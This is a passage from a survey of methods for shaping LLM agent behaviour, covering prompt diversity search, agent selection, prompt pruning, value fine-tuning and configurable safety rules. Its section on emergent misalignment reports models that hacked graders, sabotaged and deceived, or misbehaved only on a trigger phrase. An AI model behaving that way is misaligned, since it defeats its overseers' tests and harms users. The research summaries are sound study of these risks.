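An archive can also help a single agent that gets stuck. *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolves planning prompts for an agent that finds and carries objects around a simulated house. If the agent makes no progress for ten steps, the program restores the last checkpoint and switches to the stored prompt whose measured behaviour differs most from the current prompt's.

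With GPT-4, the success rate was 0.47 with this switching and 0.31 without it. When the program switched prompts without using behaviour to choose the next one, the rate was 0.41. Much of the gain came from going back and trying another prompt, and a smaller part from choosing one that produced different behaviour. An agent that books travel could benefit less, because it cannot return to a checkpoint after paying for a non-refundable fare.

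One of the two axes in this archive was the share of actions that advanced the task. This measures quality more than style, so the archive had cells for unproductive planners.

The choice of mutator limits any of these searches. *DEI* (2026) points out that every model favours certain kinds of solution, so a search with a single mutator does too. Another approach is to decide how the members of a group will differ before writing them out in full. *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations* (2026) gives the example of generating 100 concepts and ten solutions for each, instead of 1,000 solutions that might all be alike. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a similar method for simulated users, in which a model first decides which behavioural axes apply to each user and then expands each combination into a full description.

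### Selecting agents that represent a population

Quality-diversity search tries to cover every cell, whether or not real people behave as it describes. A designer with records of real people may instead want a few agents that represent them. *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2025) builds each agent by putting $K$ examples of people's answers into its prompt. An agent whose examples show a pupil getting fractions wrong should make similar mistakes.

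Let $H$ be the group of people, $L$ a set of agents and $d(h,l)$ the distance between the answers of person $h$ and agent $l$. The mismatch $g(L)$ is the average distance from a person to the nearest agent, and the value $f(L)$ is how far the set reduces the mismatch from a starting figure $D_{\max}$, which is larger than any possible distance:

$$g(L) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \min_{l \in L} d(h,l), \qquad f(L) = D_{\max} - g(L)$$

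With no agents, $f$ is defined as 0. This function is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. If the set $A$ is contained in $B$, a new agent $x$ adds at least as much to $A$ as to $B$:

$$f(A \cup \{x\}) - f(A) \ge f(B \cup \{x\}) - f(B)$$

A new agent helps only the people who are closer to it than to any agent already in the set, and there are fewer such people as the set grows.

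Finding the best set of $M$ agents is computationally hard, but a greedy algorithm gives a reasonable approximation. At each of $M$ steps, it adds whichever agent raises $f$ most. Let $F$ be the value of the best set. Adding all $M$ of that set's members to the current set would bring its value to at least $F$. Because returns diminish, at least one of them would close at least $1/M$ of the remaining gap to $F$ on its own, and the greedy choice is at least as good. After $M$ steps, the gap is at most $(1-1/M)^M F$, which is at most $F/e$. The greedy set therefore has at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value.

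For example, suppose four travellers want approval rates of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and a company can offer two of three agents, with rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With $D_{\max} = 1$, the agents have values of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.55 on their own, so the greedy algorithm picks the agent with rate 0.5 first. Adding either of the other agents raises the value to 0.75. The best pair is the agents with rates 0.1 and 0.9, which together have a value of 0.90.

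The greedy pair achieves 83 per cent of the best value, well above the guarantee. But the travellers are on average 0.25 from their nearest agent, compared with 0.10 for the best pair. The guarantee applies to $f$, so it can hold comfortably even when the mismatch is more than twice as large as necessary.

The number of possible agents is also a problem. With 50 pupils, 20 questions and $K = 3$, there are about 166 million combinations of examples. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use shortcuts. One makes an agent for each person from that person's own answers and runs the greedy algorithm on this small pool. Its guarantee is weaker:

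$$f(L) \ge \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right)(\gamma F - \rho)$$

Here $\gamma$, which is at most 1, accounts for good agents that match no single person, and $\rho$ is the error in imitating each person. Another shortcut builds each agent one example at a time and has no guarantee.

The researchers tested these methods on 50 pupils answering mathematics questions, 500 Americans answering a political survey and 100 annotator personas, played by language models, describing paintings. The third test therefore provides little evidence about people. With Gemma 3 12B, the more careful person-based version had significantly lower error on new questions than greedy selection from a random pool in all three tests.

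They also ran the mathematics test on six other models, with ten agents each. The method without a guarantee beat greedy selection from a random pool on all six models, and the careful person-based version beat it on four. Errors ranged from 0.30 to 0.37 for the method without a guarantee, compared with 0.35 to 0.46 for repeated runs of one random agent.

An error of 0.30 means that on 6 of 20 questions, either the pupil or the nearest agent was right and the other was wrong. Some of their agreement on the other 14 is luck, because one of ten agents will often match a pupil by chance. If the researchers used the new questions to find the nearest agent, as the formula for $g$ implies, the nearest of ten agents that were right or wrong at random would have an expected error of about 0.33.

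Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence by following individual agents. One agent represented pupils who were good at mental multiplication and division but weak at fractions and negative numbers. Its strengths and weaknesses on new questions closely matched those of the pupils, and the same was true of two other agents. A travel company could try the same method with records of which payments its customers approved or refused.

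### Adaptive Prompt Pruning

Both approaches so far produce agents that differ from one another. In *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation*, Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024) instead make the same agents' conversations vary more from run to run. They used records from the virtual village of Generative Agents, where the prompt for each line of dialogue includes basic facts about the character, 30 to 45 memories, earlier conversations and the surroundings. They took 20 conversations from one simulated day and ran each ten times from the same starting point, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

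Conversations later in the day varied less from run to run. Removing the memories and earlier conversations from the prompt lessened this decline, which suggests that an agent's growing history narrows what it says. Of the four kinds of information in the prompt, memories had the largest effect: removing them raised the share of distinct three-word sequences from 0.535 to 0.636. Removing all four raised it to 0.800. Chu and colleagues conclude that every part of the prompt limits diversity, but removing only the basic facts lowered the share slightly, to 0.513.

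Their method, Adaptive Prompt Pruning, removes the items that receive the most attention. For each item $u$, a program adds up the attention from the response to the item's tokens:

$$a_u = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{j=1}^{H} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{r=1}^{n} \sum_{t \in u} \alpha_{ij}(r,t)$$

In this formula, $\alpha_{ij}(r,t)$ is the attention from response token $r$ to prompt token $t$ in head $j$ of layer $i$. The model has $L$ layers with $H$ attention heads each, and the response has $n$ tokens.

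The user sets a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The program goes through the items from the highest score to the lowest and removes each one, unless that would bring the sum of the removed scores above a fraction $\lambda$ of the sum of all scores. It never removes the task instructions or the current conversation.

Suppose a simulated traveller's prompt has four removable items: a memory of missing a flight (score 0.40), a suitcase (0.25), a preference for evening flights (0.20) and a home near the airport (0.15). With $\lambda = 0.6$, the program first removes the memory of the missed flight. It keeps the suitcase, because removing it would bring the total removed to 0.65. It then removes the preference for evening flights, which brings the total to exactly 0.60. The traveller may accept a morning flight in some runs, but may also claim never to have missed a flight.

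Diversity generally rises with $\lambda$, but not in proportion, so the designer has to measure how much diversity a given setting produces. The model redistributes its attention over whatever remains, so at $\lambda = 0.6$ the attention on removable items fell by only 19 per cent. The table compares pruning with two simpler methods. Lower similarity means more diversity, and GPT-4 rated coherence out of 5.

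| Method | Similarity between runs | Distinct three-word sequences | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.791 | 0.535 | 4.1 |
| Higher temperature | 0.791 | 0.578 | 4.2 |
| Pruning with $\lambda = 0.85$ | 0.771 | 0.594 | 4.5 |
| Ten candidate lines, one chosen at random | 0.634 | 0.695 | 3.5 |

Pruning gave a modest gain without hurting coherence, while choosing among ten candidates gave much more variety but less coherent dialogue.

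Pruned agents can contradict information removed from their prompts. Llama 3 rated its own responses for inconsistency with that information, from 1 to 10. The average was lowest with the full prompt and highest when the program removed every item it could. The second-highest average came at $\lambda = 0.15$, so even light pruning can increase inconsistency. A revision step therefore replaces any response scoring above 6.67 with another candidate, up to three times. The revised responses scored lower for inconsistency than those from the full prompt and kept most of the variety that pruning added.

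That improvement is hard to interpret. The revision step picks responses with low scores, so a low average from the same judge is expected, and the researchers did not check the scores against human judgement. Llama 3's averages ranged from 7.02 to 7.88, above the threshold for a conflict even with the full prompt, while GPT-4o mini's ranged from 3.00 to 6.68. Revision also cannot supply missing facts, so if someone asks an agent about its university subject and the program has removed that item, every candidate response may be wrong.

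Pruning requires access to the model's attention weights, so it is mostly limited to models that a company runs itself. It is better suited to simulated travellers than to the agent that books trips for real travellers, because a forgotten preference in a real booking could cost money.

### Variety in words and variety in actions

These methods can find only the variety that someone measures. A search over approval rates and numbers of searches, for example, does not select for variety in what the agents assume about luggage. The kitchen experiment gives mildly encouraging evidence that other variety can emerge anyway. In the open kitchen without messages, the search also filled more cells on measures it had not used, 32.8 per cent against 24.1. But several of those measures were closely related to the ones it had used, since a cook who chops more onions usually picks up more onions too.

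Measures of wording can also be misleading. When Chu and colleagues reversed the order of the parts in the prompt, conversations became repetitive, and the final line was a duplicate in 66.5 per cent of cases, up from 7.9 per cent. Similarity between runs nevertheless fell from 0.791 to 0.747, which would normally indicate more diversity. The repetition was visible in the share of distinct three-word sequences, which dropped to 0.191.

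Paglieri and colleagues evolved the program that writes the personas, rather than the personas themselves, and scored each version by how widely its personas' questionnaire answers were spread. On new topics, the best program's personas covered 82 per cent of the space of possible answers, compared with 65 per cent for a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had designed for diversity. The evolved program's personas also covered more of the range of personality scores found in 1,000 real people, 62.9 per cent against 54.1.

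The team also had personas respond to a car crash caused by a distracted driver. Personas from the comparison methods stayed polite and cooperative, while some of the evolved personas were openly frustrated. This test goes beyond a questionnaire, but it still only shows differences in what the personas say.

Measuring actions, as the kitchen study did, avoids this problem, but the results can still be due to chance. Suppose the travel agent asks before paying in 30 per cent of its runs, whatever the prompt. If the designer runs each prompt three times and classifies it by the majority result, each prompt has a 22 per cent chance of being placed in the "often asks" cell. After 20 prompts, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one has been placed there. The archive would then appear to contain two kinds of agent when there is only one.

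The designer should therefore run every stored prompt again on new trips, including some with refunds or complaints, and keep only the prompts that produce the expected behaviour in, for example, at least nine of ten runs. For the behaviour "often asks", a prompt with no effect would pass this test about once in 7,000 attempts.

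## Training an agent toward one chosen behaviour

Even a well-tested prompt may not work in every run. Other text in the context can weaken its effect, users can argue against it, and its effect can change with the task, as it did between the three story games. A designer who wants the same disposition everywhere may prefer to train it into the weights.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Wei Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026; not the Lu team that studied the Assistant Axis) compare this to a familiar choice in economics between writing rules for each situation and choosing a participant whose preferences already lead to the wanted behaviour. The drawback is that the effects of training are harder to inspect than a prompt, and nobody can undo them by deleting a line.

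The designer can specify the disposition in two main ways. One is to give examples of the wanted behaviour, which can come from people, from another model's trajectories or from a formula. The other is to reward the behaviour when it occurs.

### Examples computed from a formula

Lu and colleagues used the sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. If both cooperate, each gets $R$ points, and if both defect, each gets $P$. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the other gets $S$, with $T > R > P > S$. Each player is equally likely to move first or second, so a strategy $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3)$ gives the probabilities of cooperating when moving first, when moving second after the other player cooperates, and when moving second after the other player defects.

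Let $V(x, y)$ be the expected points for a player with strategy $x$ against one with strategy $y$, averaged over the two roles, and let $\hat y$ be what the player believes about others. The self-interested type maximises

$$u_{\text{self}}(x) = V(x, \hat y)$$

The moral type also considers what would happen if the other player followed the same strategy:

$$u_{\text{moral}}(x) = (1-\kappa)\,V(x, \hat y) + \kappa\, V(x, x)$$

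The second term is a version of Kant's rule that one should act as one would want everyone to act. The researchers set the weight $\kappa$ to 0.5 and $\hat y$ to (0.33, 0.28, 0.11), the average guesses that people in an earlier experiment had made about how often others would cooperate.

One of their games has $T = 90$, $R = 81$, $P = 38$ and $S = 34$. A self-interested second mover always defects, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. For a first mover, cooperating is worth an expected $0.28 \times 81 + 0.72 \times 34 = 47.16$ points, and defecting is worth $0.11 \times 90 + 0.89 \times 38 = 43.72$. A self-interested agent therefore cooperates as first mover and defects as second mover, or (1, 0, 0).

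The moral type reaches a different answer, as the totals for three strategies show:

| Strategy | $V(x, \hat y)$ | $V(x, x)$ | Moral total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |

Returning cooperation lowers the player's expected payoff by 1.5 points but raises the payoff under a shared strategy from 62 to 81. In this game, any $\kappa$ above about 0.07 would lead the player to return cooperation.

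The researchers turned such answers into training data by writing each one up as a short conversation. A system message states the agent's goal, a user message describes the game, and the reply works through the calculation and ends with the three choices. They made 400 conversations for each type, all with different payoffs, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. In 320 of the 400, the right answer differed from what an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality would choose, so that the examples would not teach either preference by accident.

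### What the tuned agents learned

The table compares the tuned agents with untuned GPT-4o and with GPT-4o prompted with a description of each type. The last two rows come from games that were not in the training data. In the trust game, a player who has received an investment can return part of the gain or keep it all. In the ultimatum game, a player can accept an unequal split or refuse it, and refusing leaves both players with 10 points.

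| Behaviour | Untuned | Self-interested: prompted | Self-interested: tuned | Moral: prompted | Moral: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates first | 97% | 66% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Returns cooperation | 98% | 100% | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| Cooperates after defection | 2% | 34% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Returns money (trust) | 95% | 97% | 55% | 99% | 88% |
| Accepts unequal split (ultimatum) | 92% | 95% | 56% | 52% | 49% |

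Training produced self-interested behaviour that prompting did not. When instructed to act as a purely self-interested participant, GPT-4o still returned cooperation every time, while the tuned agent never did. Lu and colleagues accept that a more detailed prompt might have worked, but they regard that as writing the decision rule into the prompt.

The moral agent's averages are less informative, because untuned GPT-4o already cooperated almost always. A game with $T = 90$, $R = 45$, $P = 15$ and $S = 10$ is a better test. Two players who always cooperate get 45 each, but if second movers defect after the first mover cooperates, the payoffs for the two roles average 50. Returning cooperation is therefore the worse rule for everyone to follow. The tuned moral agent returned it in 32 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent for the untuned model and 98 per cent for the prompted one. The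 tuned agent had apparently learned some of this calculation, not just to cooperate.

The self-interested agent seems to rely more on habit. It cooperated as first mover in every game, including the one just described, where cooperating was worth about 28 points and defecting about 50 by its own stated guesses about other players. Lu and colleagues suspect that this behaviour comes from the training set, which contained many games where cooperating first was best. For this type, the other two choices are always to defect, so a model could match a large share of the examples by answering (1, 0, 0) without calculating.

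Outside the training game, the agent was often not self-interested. It returned money in 55 per cent of trust games, although keeping it always pays more. In the ultimatum game, it refused the most unequal offer every time when accepting would have given it 15 points instead of 10. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, with no special training, kept the money and accepted every unequal offer, so they fitted the self-interested formula better than the agent trained on it. Small details of the examples also mattered. Without the lines that gave it an identity, the self-interested agent returned money in only 9 per cent of trust games.

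### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues then asked the agents about self-driving cars. All of them, tuned or not, said that a car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, but they differed in how willing they were to buy such a car. On a scale of 0 to 100, the self-interested agent's willingness averaged 87.5 when the other passenger was a coworker and 20 when it was a family member. The corresponding averages were 67 and 66 for the moral agent, and 71 and 66 for untuned GPT-4o.

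The researchers interpret the self-interested agent's drop as a response to personal stakes. But with a family member on board, the same agent rated its willingness to buy a car that protects its passengers at 0, which is strange for a self-interested buyer.

In the other application, two copies of an agent set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.473 and the monopoly price was 1.925. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other also encouraged risky experiments and noted that lower prices usually lead to more sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds.

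| Prompt | Untuned | Self-interested | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit | 1.838 | 1.726 | 1.639 |
| Experiments and undercutting | 1.528 | 1.475 | 1.436 |

Both kinds of training lowered prices, and moral training lowered them more. This result is useful for a company worried about accidental collusion, though it comes from three runs per condition. The prompt still had a large effect. Changing it moved the moral agents' price by 0.203, while moral training moved the price by 0.199 under the profit prompt and by 0.092 under the other prompt. Designers therefore still need to test prompts after training an agent.

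A travel company could use the same method to teach its agent when to ask the traveller. Suppose one booking in ten is wrong, a wrong booking wastes its full price, and travellers would pay €5 to avoid an interruption. Asking is then worthwhile for bookings above €50, because a tenth of the price exceeds €5. The company could apply this rule to several hundred invented bookings and write out the reasoning for each. The set should include many bookings on both sides of €50, or the model may learn to always ask.

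### Rewards for moral behaviour

Writing a reward is often easier than working out the right answer for every case, because the agent finds the behaviour by trial and error. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

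Their deontological reward enforces a duty, which is not to defect against someone who has just cooperated. The utilitarian reward counts the total good. If $g$ and $g'$ are the points of the agent and its opponent in a round, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{deon}} = \begin{cases} -3 & \text{if the agent defects after the opponent cooperated} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad r_{\text{util}} = g + g'$$

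A third reward adds the deontological penalty to the agent's own points, and a fourth is the points alone. Suppose the opponent cooperated last time and does so again. The agent's move then earns:

| Reward | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 3 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | −3 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 |
| Own points plus penalty | 3 | 1 |

Only the plain points favour defecting here. If the opponent defected last time, the deontological reward is 0 for either move. The utilitarian reward favours cooperation by 2 points whatever the opponent does, so "maximise the total" and "always cooperate" are the same policy in this game, and an agent trained on it cannot learn the difference.

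The agents trained for 1,000 episodes, mainly against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. The agent rewarded with plain game points learned to defect. The agent given the deontological reward almost entirely stopped defecting against cooperators, and during training it also cooperated more than the rule required. The utilitarian agent learned mutual cooperation. The prompt asked every agent for the move that would earn it the most points, so training with the moral rewards overrode an explicit instruction.

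Tennant and colleagues also tested whether training can reverse selfish behaviour. They rewarded an agent for its own points for 500 episodes, then switched to a moral reward for another 500. The agent became less selfish, but it did not cooperate as much as agents that had received a moral reward from the start. The researchers call this unlearning, by which they mean a change of priorities, and the model can presumably still exploit an opponent.

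### How far the rewarded behaviour travels

To test transfer, the researchers had the agents play a random opponent in four other games with the same layout, with the moves renamed "action3" and "action4". The deontological agent kept its rule in nearly all cases. It usually defected after the opponent defected and almost never after the opponent cooperated, so it was responding to the opponent's last move, though copying that move would produce the same pattern.

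The utilitarian agent cooperated in all four games. In one of them, each player gets 4 points if both defect and only 1 if both cooperate, so mutual cooperation gives a joint total of 2 instead of 8. The agent had learned to cooperate in training, where cooperation maximised the joint total, and it continued to cooperate when this was no longer the case.

Other checks suggest that the agents had partly learned to choose particular labels. When the original two labels swapped meanings, agents kept choosing the familiar label, so the selfish agent looked moral and the moral ones looked selfish. Describing the payoffs in sentences made little difference. But when the prompt told a story about two flatmates deciding whether to clean, or named the prisoner's dilemma without listing payoffs, choices moved closer to random, though they still leaned in the trained direction.

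*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) used written dilemmas instead of games, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life. Each scenario offers two actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through the scenarios from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics standpoints and recorded which action each favours. The researchers kept 171 scenarios on which the standpoints disagreed, using 119 to train Qwen3-4B and 50 to test it.

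The reward was 3 for choosing the target framework's action, −1 for the other action and −3 for an unclear answer. The agent could get up to 2 more for using the framework's vocabulary in its reasoning. Even with the full bonus, the wrong action scores only $-1 + 2 = 1$, which is less than the 3 for the right action. However, the agent gets the bonus for using the words whether or not its reasoning depends on them.

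Their alignment score starts with $s_f$, the share of framework $f$'s preferred actions that the agent chooses, and compares it with the shares for all the frameworks:

$$\tilde s_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_{f'} e^{s_{f'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a positive constant that controls how much the score exaggerates differences between the shares. If an agent's shares are 0.70, 0.35 and 0.30, the first framework scores 0.95 with $\tau = 0.1$ but 0.42 with $\tau = 1$. A score of 0.95 therefore does not mean the agent followed the framework 95 per cent of the time.

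When the prompt mentioned no framework, the utilitarian score on the unseen scenarios rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The model already leaned towards virtue ethics, with a score of 0.586, and training towards it lowered that score.

These are the best scores reached at any point in training, and An and Du picked them using the same 50 scenarios, so they are probably somewhat too high. The deontological score peaked at step 75 of 150 and then fell. An agent could also raise its utilitarian score somewhat by leaning towards the second-listed action, which the utilitarian labels favour in 41 per cent of scenarios, compared with 25 per cent for deontology and 28 per cent for virtue ethics. Even so, a shift this large after training on 119 dilemmas shows that a small model's choices can be changed with little data.

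### When narrow training spreads

The main objection to training a disposition into a model is that a small, targeted dataset can change behaviour far outside its target. The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

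Training on insecure code had no such effect when the user in the examples requested it for a computer security class. The effect therefore seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's character, not on the code alone.

Research on the model's internals supports that reading. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared activations before and after such training and found a feature associated with toxic characters. They could raise or lower the misalignment by adjusting this feature. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why the harmful behaviour becomes general. In their experiments with harmful advice, a model could fit the examples with a smaller change to its weights by becoming generally harmful than by becoming harmful on only one subject.

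The spread can also be harmless but odd. In a later study, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began answering unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

The most relevant evidence for agents comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). A model that learned to cheat the graders of its coding tasks then engaged in sabotage and deception in other tests. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks, so a company that tested it only in chat would have missed the problem.

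Several remedies have worked in experiments. The OpenAI team restored good behaviour with further training on a few hundred harmless examples. Another method, inoculation prompting, adds a line to the training prompts that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then omits it when the model is used. The model can then fit the examples by following an instruction, without becoming a different character. In Anthropic's study, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misalignment, although the model still learned to cheat. However, a model that behaves well in tests may still be misaligned. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

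### Whether the value-training studies looked for it

Of the three value-training studies, only Lu and colleagues' included standard safety tests. Tuning left factual accuracy about the same, slightly reduced needless refusals, and raised resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) from 0.22 to 0.84. The paper reports one set of scores for "the fine-tuned model" and does not specify whether this is the self-interested agent, which is the greater worry, or the moral one.

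The jailbreak result is welcome, but it is a very large side effect of tuning on only 400 prisoner's dilemmas, and nobody has explained it. The tuned model might be safer, or it might have become worse at following the elaborate instructions that jailbreaks rely on. None of the four tests includes the kind of open question that exposed the problem in Betley and colleagues' model.

Tennant and colleagues tried three prompts without payoffs, each asking the agent to choose between two labelled actions. When the prompt mentioned a game, most of the tuned models favoured one label, choosing it over 80 per cent of the time. When the prompt also gave the opponent's last move, the selfish agent exploited cooperation more often than it would have by chance. The researchers warn that selfishness learned in one setting may appear in others, but add that the model may just have learned to prefer one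 position in a pair of labels. An and Du did not test behaviour outside moral dilemmas.

These studies therefore leave open whether training an agent to be selfish, or even moral, changes its character more widely. A travel company that wants its agent to book small items without asking can at least avoid one known risk by including the traveller's instruction to go ahead in each training example. Without that instruction, the model may learn that it is the kind of agent that spends a traveller's money without permission. After training, the company should compare the old and new models on open-ended questions as well as on its usual test trips.

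## Training one agent to hold many behaviours

An agent trained to always ask before paying suits only some travellers. To serve all of them, a company needs one agent with several good ways of working and a reliable means of choosing between them.

Researchers have separately tried to make a model follow many different instructions about its behaviour and to make its successful runs differ more from each other. Training on instructions raises $I(b;r)$, the part of the variety in behaviour $b$ that the request $r$ accounts for. Training for varied runs usually raises $H(b \mid r)$, the variety that remains under a single request, but this may or may not help anyone choose among the results.

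### Pairing instructions with behaviour

For a setting to work, the training data must include the same task under different settings, each with a matching response. The trip to Berlin might appear once with the instruction "ask before every payment" and a run in which the agent asks, and again with "book without asking" and a run in which it books directly. If every example contained the same instruction, the model could do equally well by ignoring it.

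The same quantities measure how strongly training on the data favours using the setting. A model that ignores the setting can at best predict the overall mix of behaviours, with an average loss of $H(b)$ bits. Using the setting can reduce the loss to $H(b \mid r)$, a reduction of $I(b;r)$ bits. When the setting fully determines whether the agent asks, the reduction is 1 bit per decision if the agent asks in half of the examples, but only 0.29 bits if it asks in 95 per cent of them.

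In an early test of this approach, *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained chat models to follow "safety configs", which are system-prompt descriptions of the content a customer allows the model to write. A games company, for example, might allow blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

The researchers sorted risky content into eight categories. A config can allow any combination of these, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possibilities. They wrote each one using ten templates, which produced 2,560 configs. They then paired each training prompt with four configs, including one that allowed no risky content and one that allowed all the risks in the prompt.

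They then scored candidate responses with a small penalty for allowed risky content, a medium one for failing to answer and a large one for forbidden content. Suppose the penalties are 0.1, 1 and 3, and a user requests a violent scene. If the config allows violence, the penalty is 0.1 for writing the scene and 1 for refusing, so writing the scene is better. If the config forbids violence, the penalty for writing the scene is 3, so refusing is better. Because the better response depends on the config, the scoring rewards the model for taking the config into account.

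This produced 122,000 preference pairs, which the researchers used for supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first on the kinds of config it saw in training and then on configs involving risks left out of training. The remaining responses were refusals or otherwise unhelpful.

| Method | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with five examples | 28.6% / 20.2% | 1.8% / 3.0% |
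| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47.5% / 40.4% | 17.2% / 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 52.0% / 42.8% | 5.2% / 8.0% |

Training nearly doubled the share of responses that were useful and followed the rules. Fine-tuning on good responses alone made the model too likely to answer, and DPO corrected much of this by also training it on responses to avoid. But the final model still broke the rules more often than the prompted one, which rarely broke them partly because it was often unhelpful. When the trained model checked its own responses and replaced those it classified as forbidden with refusals, violations on the familiar configs fell to 3.0 per cent, but useful responses fell to 45.5 per cent.

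A 3 per cent violation rate would be too high for a payment limit, so the harness would still have to enforce it. Zhang and colleagues also keep end users from controlling the configs by having the model's provider review each one before use.

### Settings for how often an agent asks

The later paper *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) applies similar training to an agent's questions. In its pool of preferences, a user may, for example, want no questions, one question at a time, at least three questions, or questions only after the agent has tried alone and met a real obstacle. The agent loses reward when it goes against the current user's preference. The penalty weight is 0.5 for asking several questions of someone who wants one at a time and 0.1 for asking an amateur technical questions.

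Such a penalty deters the agent only if it exceeds the expected gain from asking. Suppose success is worth 1, and asking an unwanted question raises the chance of success from 60 to 90 per cent. Asking then adds 0.3 on average, so a penalty of 0.1 would not stop the agent but a penalty of 0.5 would. The preferences are also separate options rather than points on a scale. A traveller could choose "no questions", but no option in the pool directly corresponds to asking before half of all payments.

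*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains agents to judge when a question is worth asking. It adds a reward for the information gained from each question to the usual outcome reward, and uses a simulated user who knows what the request really means. This could improve a travel agent's judgement, but the reward has no term for how much a particular traveller minds interruptions. With such a term, the agent could ask a cautious traveller about every doubtful booking and a hurried one only about the most important.

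### Learning a preference from examples

Some travellers never open the settings, but their past choices may show what they want. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) use the term in-context steerability for a model's ability to adjust its predictions to new information in the prompt. They distinguish this from using examples to bring out knowledge the model already has. A traveller's last ten approvals, for instance, are new information because the model could not have known them.

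They found that ordinary post-training often weakens this ability. They compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models on tasks such as predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. The instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On tests of general ability, which also included examples in the prompt, it was less accurate in 2 of 24 comparisons and more accurate in 8.

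Spectrum Tuning trains a pretrained model on sequences from more than 40 data sources. A sequence usually begins with a description, followed by several outputs from the same source, such as one person's survey answers. The model predicts each output from everything before it, and only the outputs count towards the loss. For the first output it has only the description, so the best prediction spreads probability over every output that fits the description. It can then narrow that distribution with each further output.

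Suppose half of all travellers always want to be asked before a payment, and the other half want to be asked for one payment in five. The best first prediction of the probability that a new traveller wants to be asked is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. If this traveller wants to be asked the first time, the probability that they belong to the first group rises to $0.5/0.6 \approx 0.83$, and the prediction for their next payment rises to 0.87. If they don't, they must belong to the second group, and the prediction falls to 0.2. Training on many such sequences teaches a model to make these updates.

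On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the tuned models had a lower loss than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 comparisons. But their top choice was right significantly more often in only 3 comparisons and less often in 2, so most of the gain came from assigning better probabilities to the answers.

The tuned models also gave more varied answers. When Gemma answered 100 times from a description alone, the tuned version averaged 40.5 distinct valid answers per task, compared with at most 6.2 for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. This count treats any two different strings as distinct answers, so it is a weak measure of variety in behaviour.

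The tuned models generally did worse than the instruction-tuned ones on tests of general ability, and often failed to meet exact requirements such as "in five words". A travel company might therefore use a tuned model alongside its booking agent to estimate what each traveller wants, and have the harness turn that estimate into a setting. The booking agent should not ask with a probability of 0.6, because that would turn uncertainty about the traveller into random behaviour.

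### Separate characters in one model

A designer can also attach a behaviour to a name. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, trained GPT-4o on a game in which one speaker tries to get the other to say a secret codeword. The model had one codeword when it played as the ordinary assistant and a different one when the system prompt told it to simulate "Quanta-Lingua", a made-up name.

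When asked after training which of the two characters was more likely to steer a conversation towards a particular codeword, the models gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.82. This shows that they had learned to distinguish the characters, but games played as each character would be stronger evidence that the models behave differently in each role.

Training one character can also affect others. In another experiment, the researchers trained the ordinary assistant to choose risky options. The model then described other people, such as a user's friend Lucy, as risk-seeking too, though less strongly. The researchers almost eliminated this effect by adding training questions about six other people, answered as the untrained model would. The added questions worked even for people who did not appear in the training data.

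Training data for a setting should therefore include examples of what the setting leaves unchanged. For "book without asking", the travel company could include cancellations that still need the traveller's approval.

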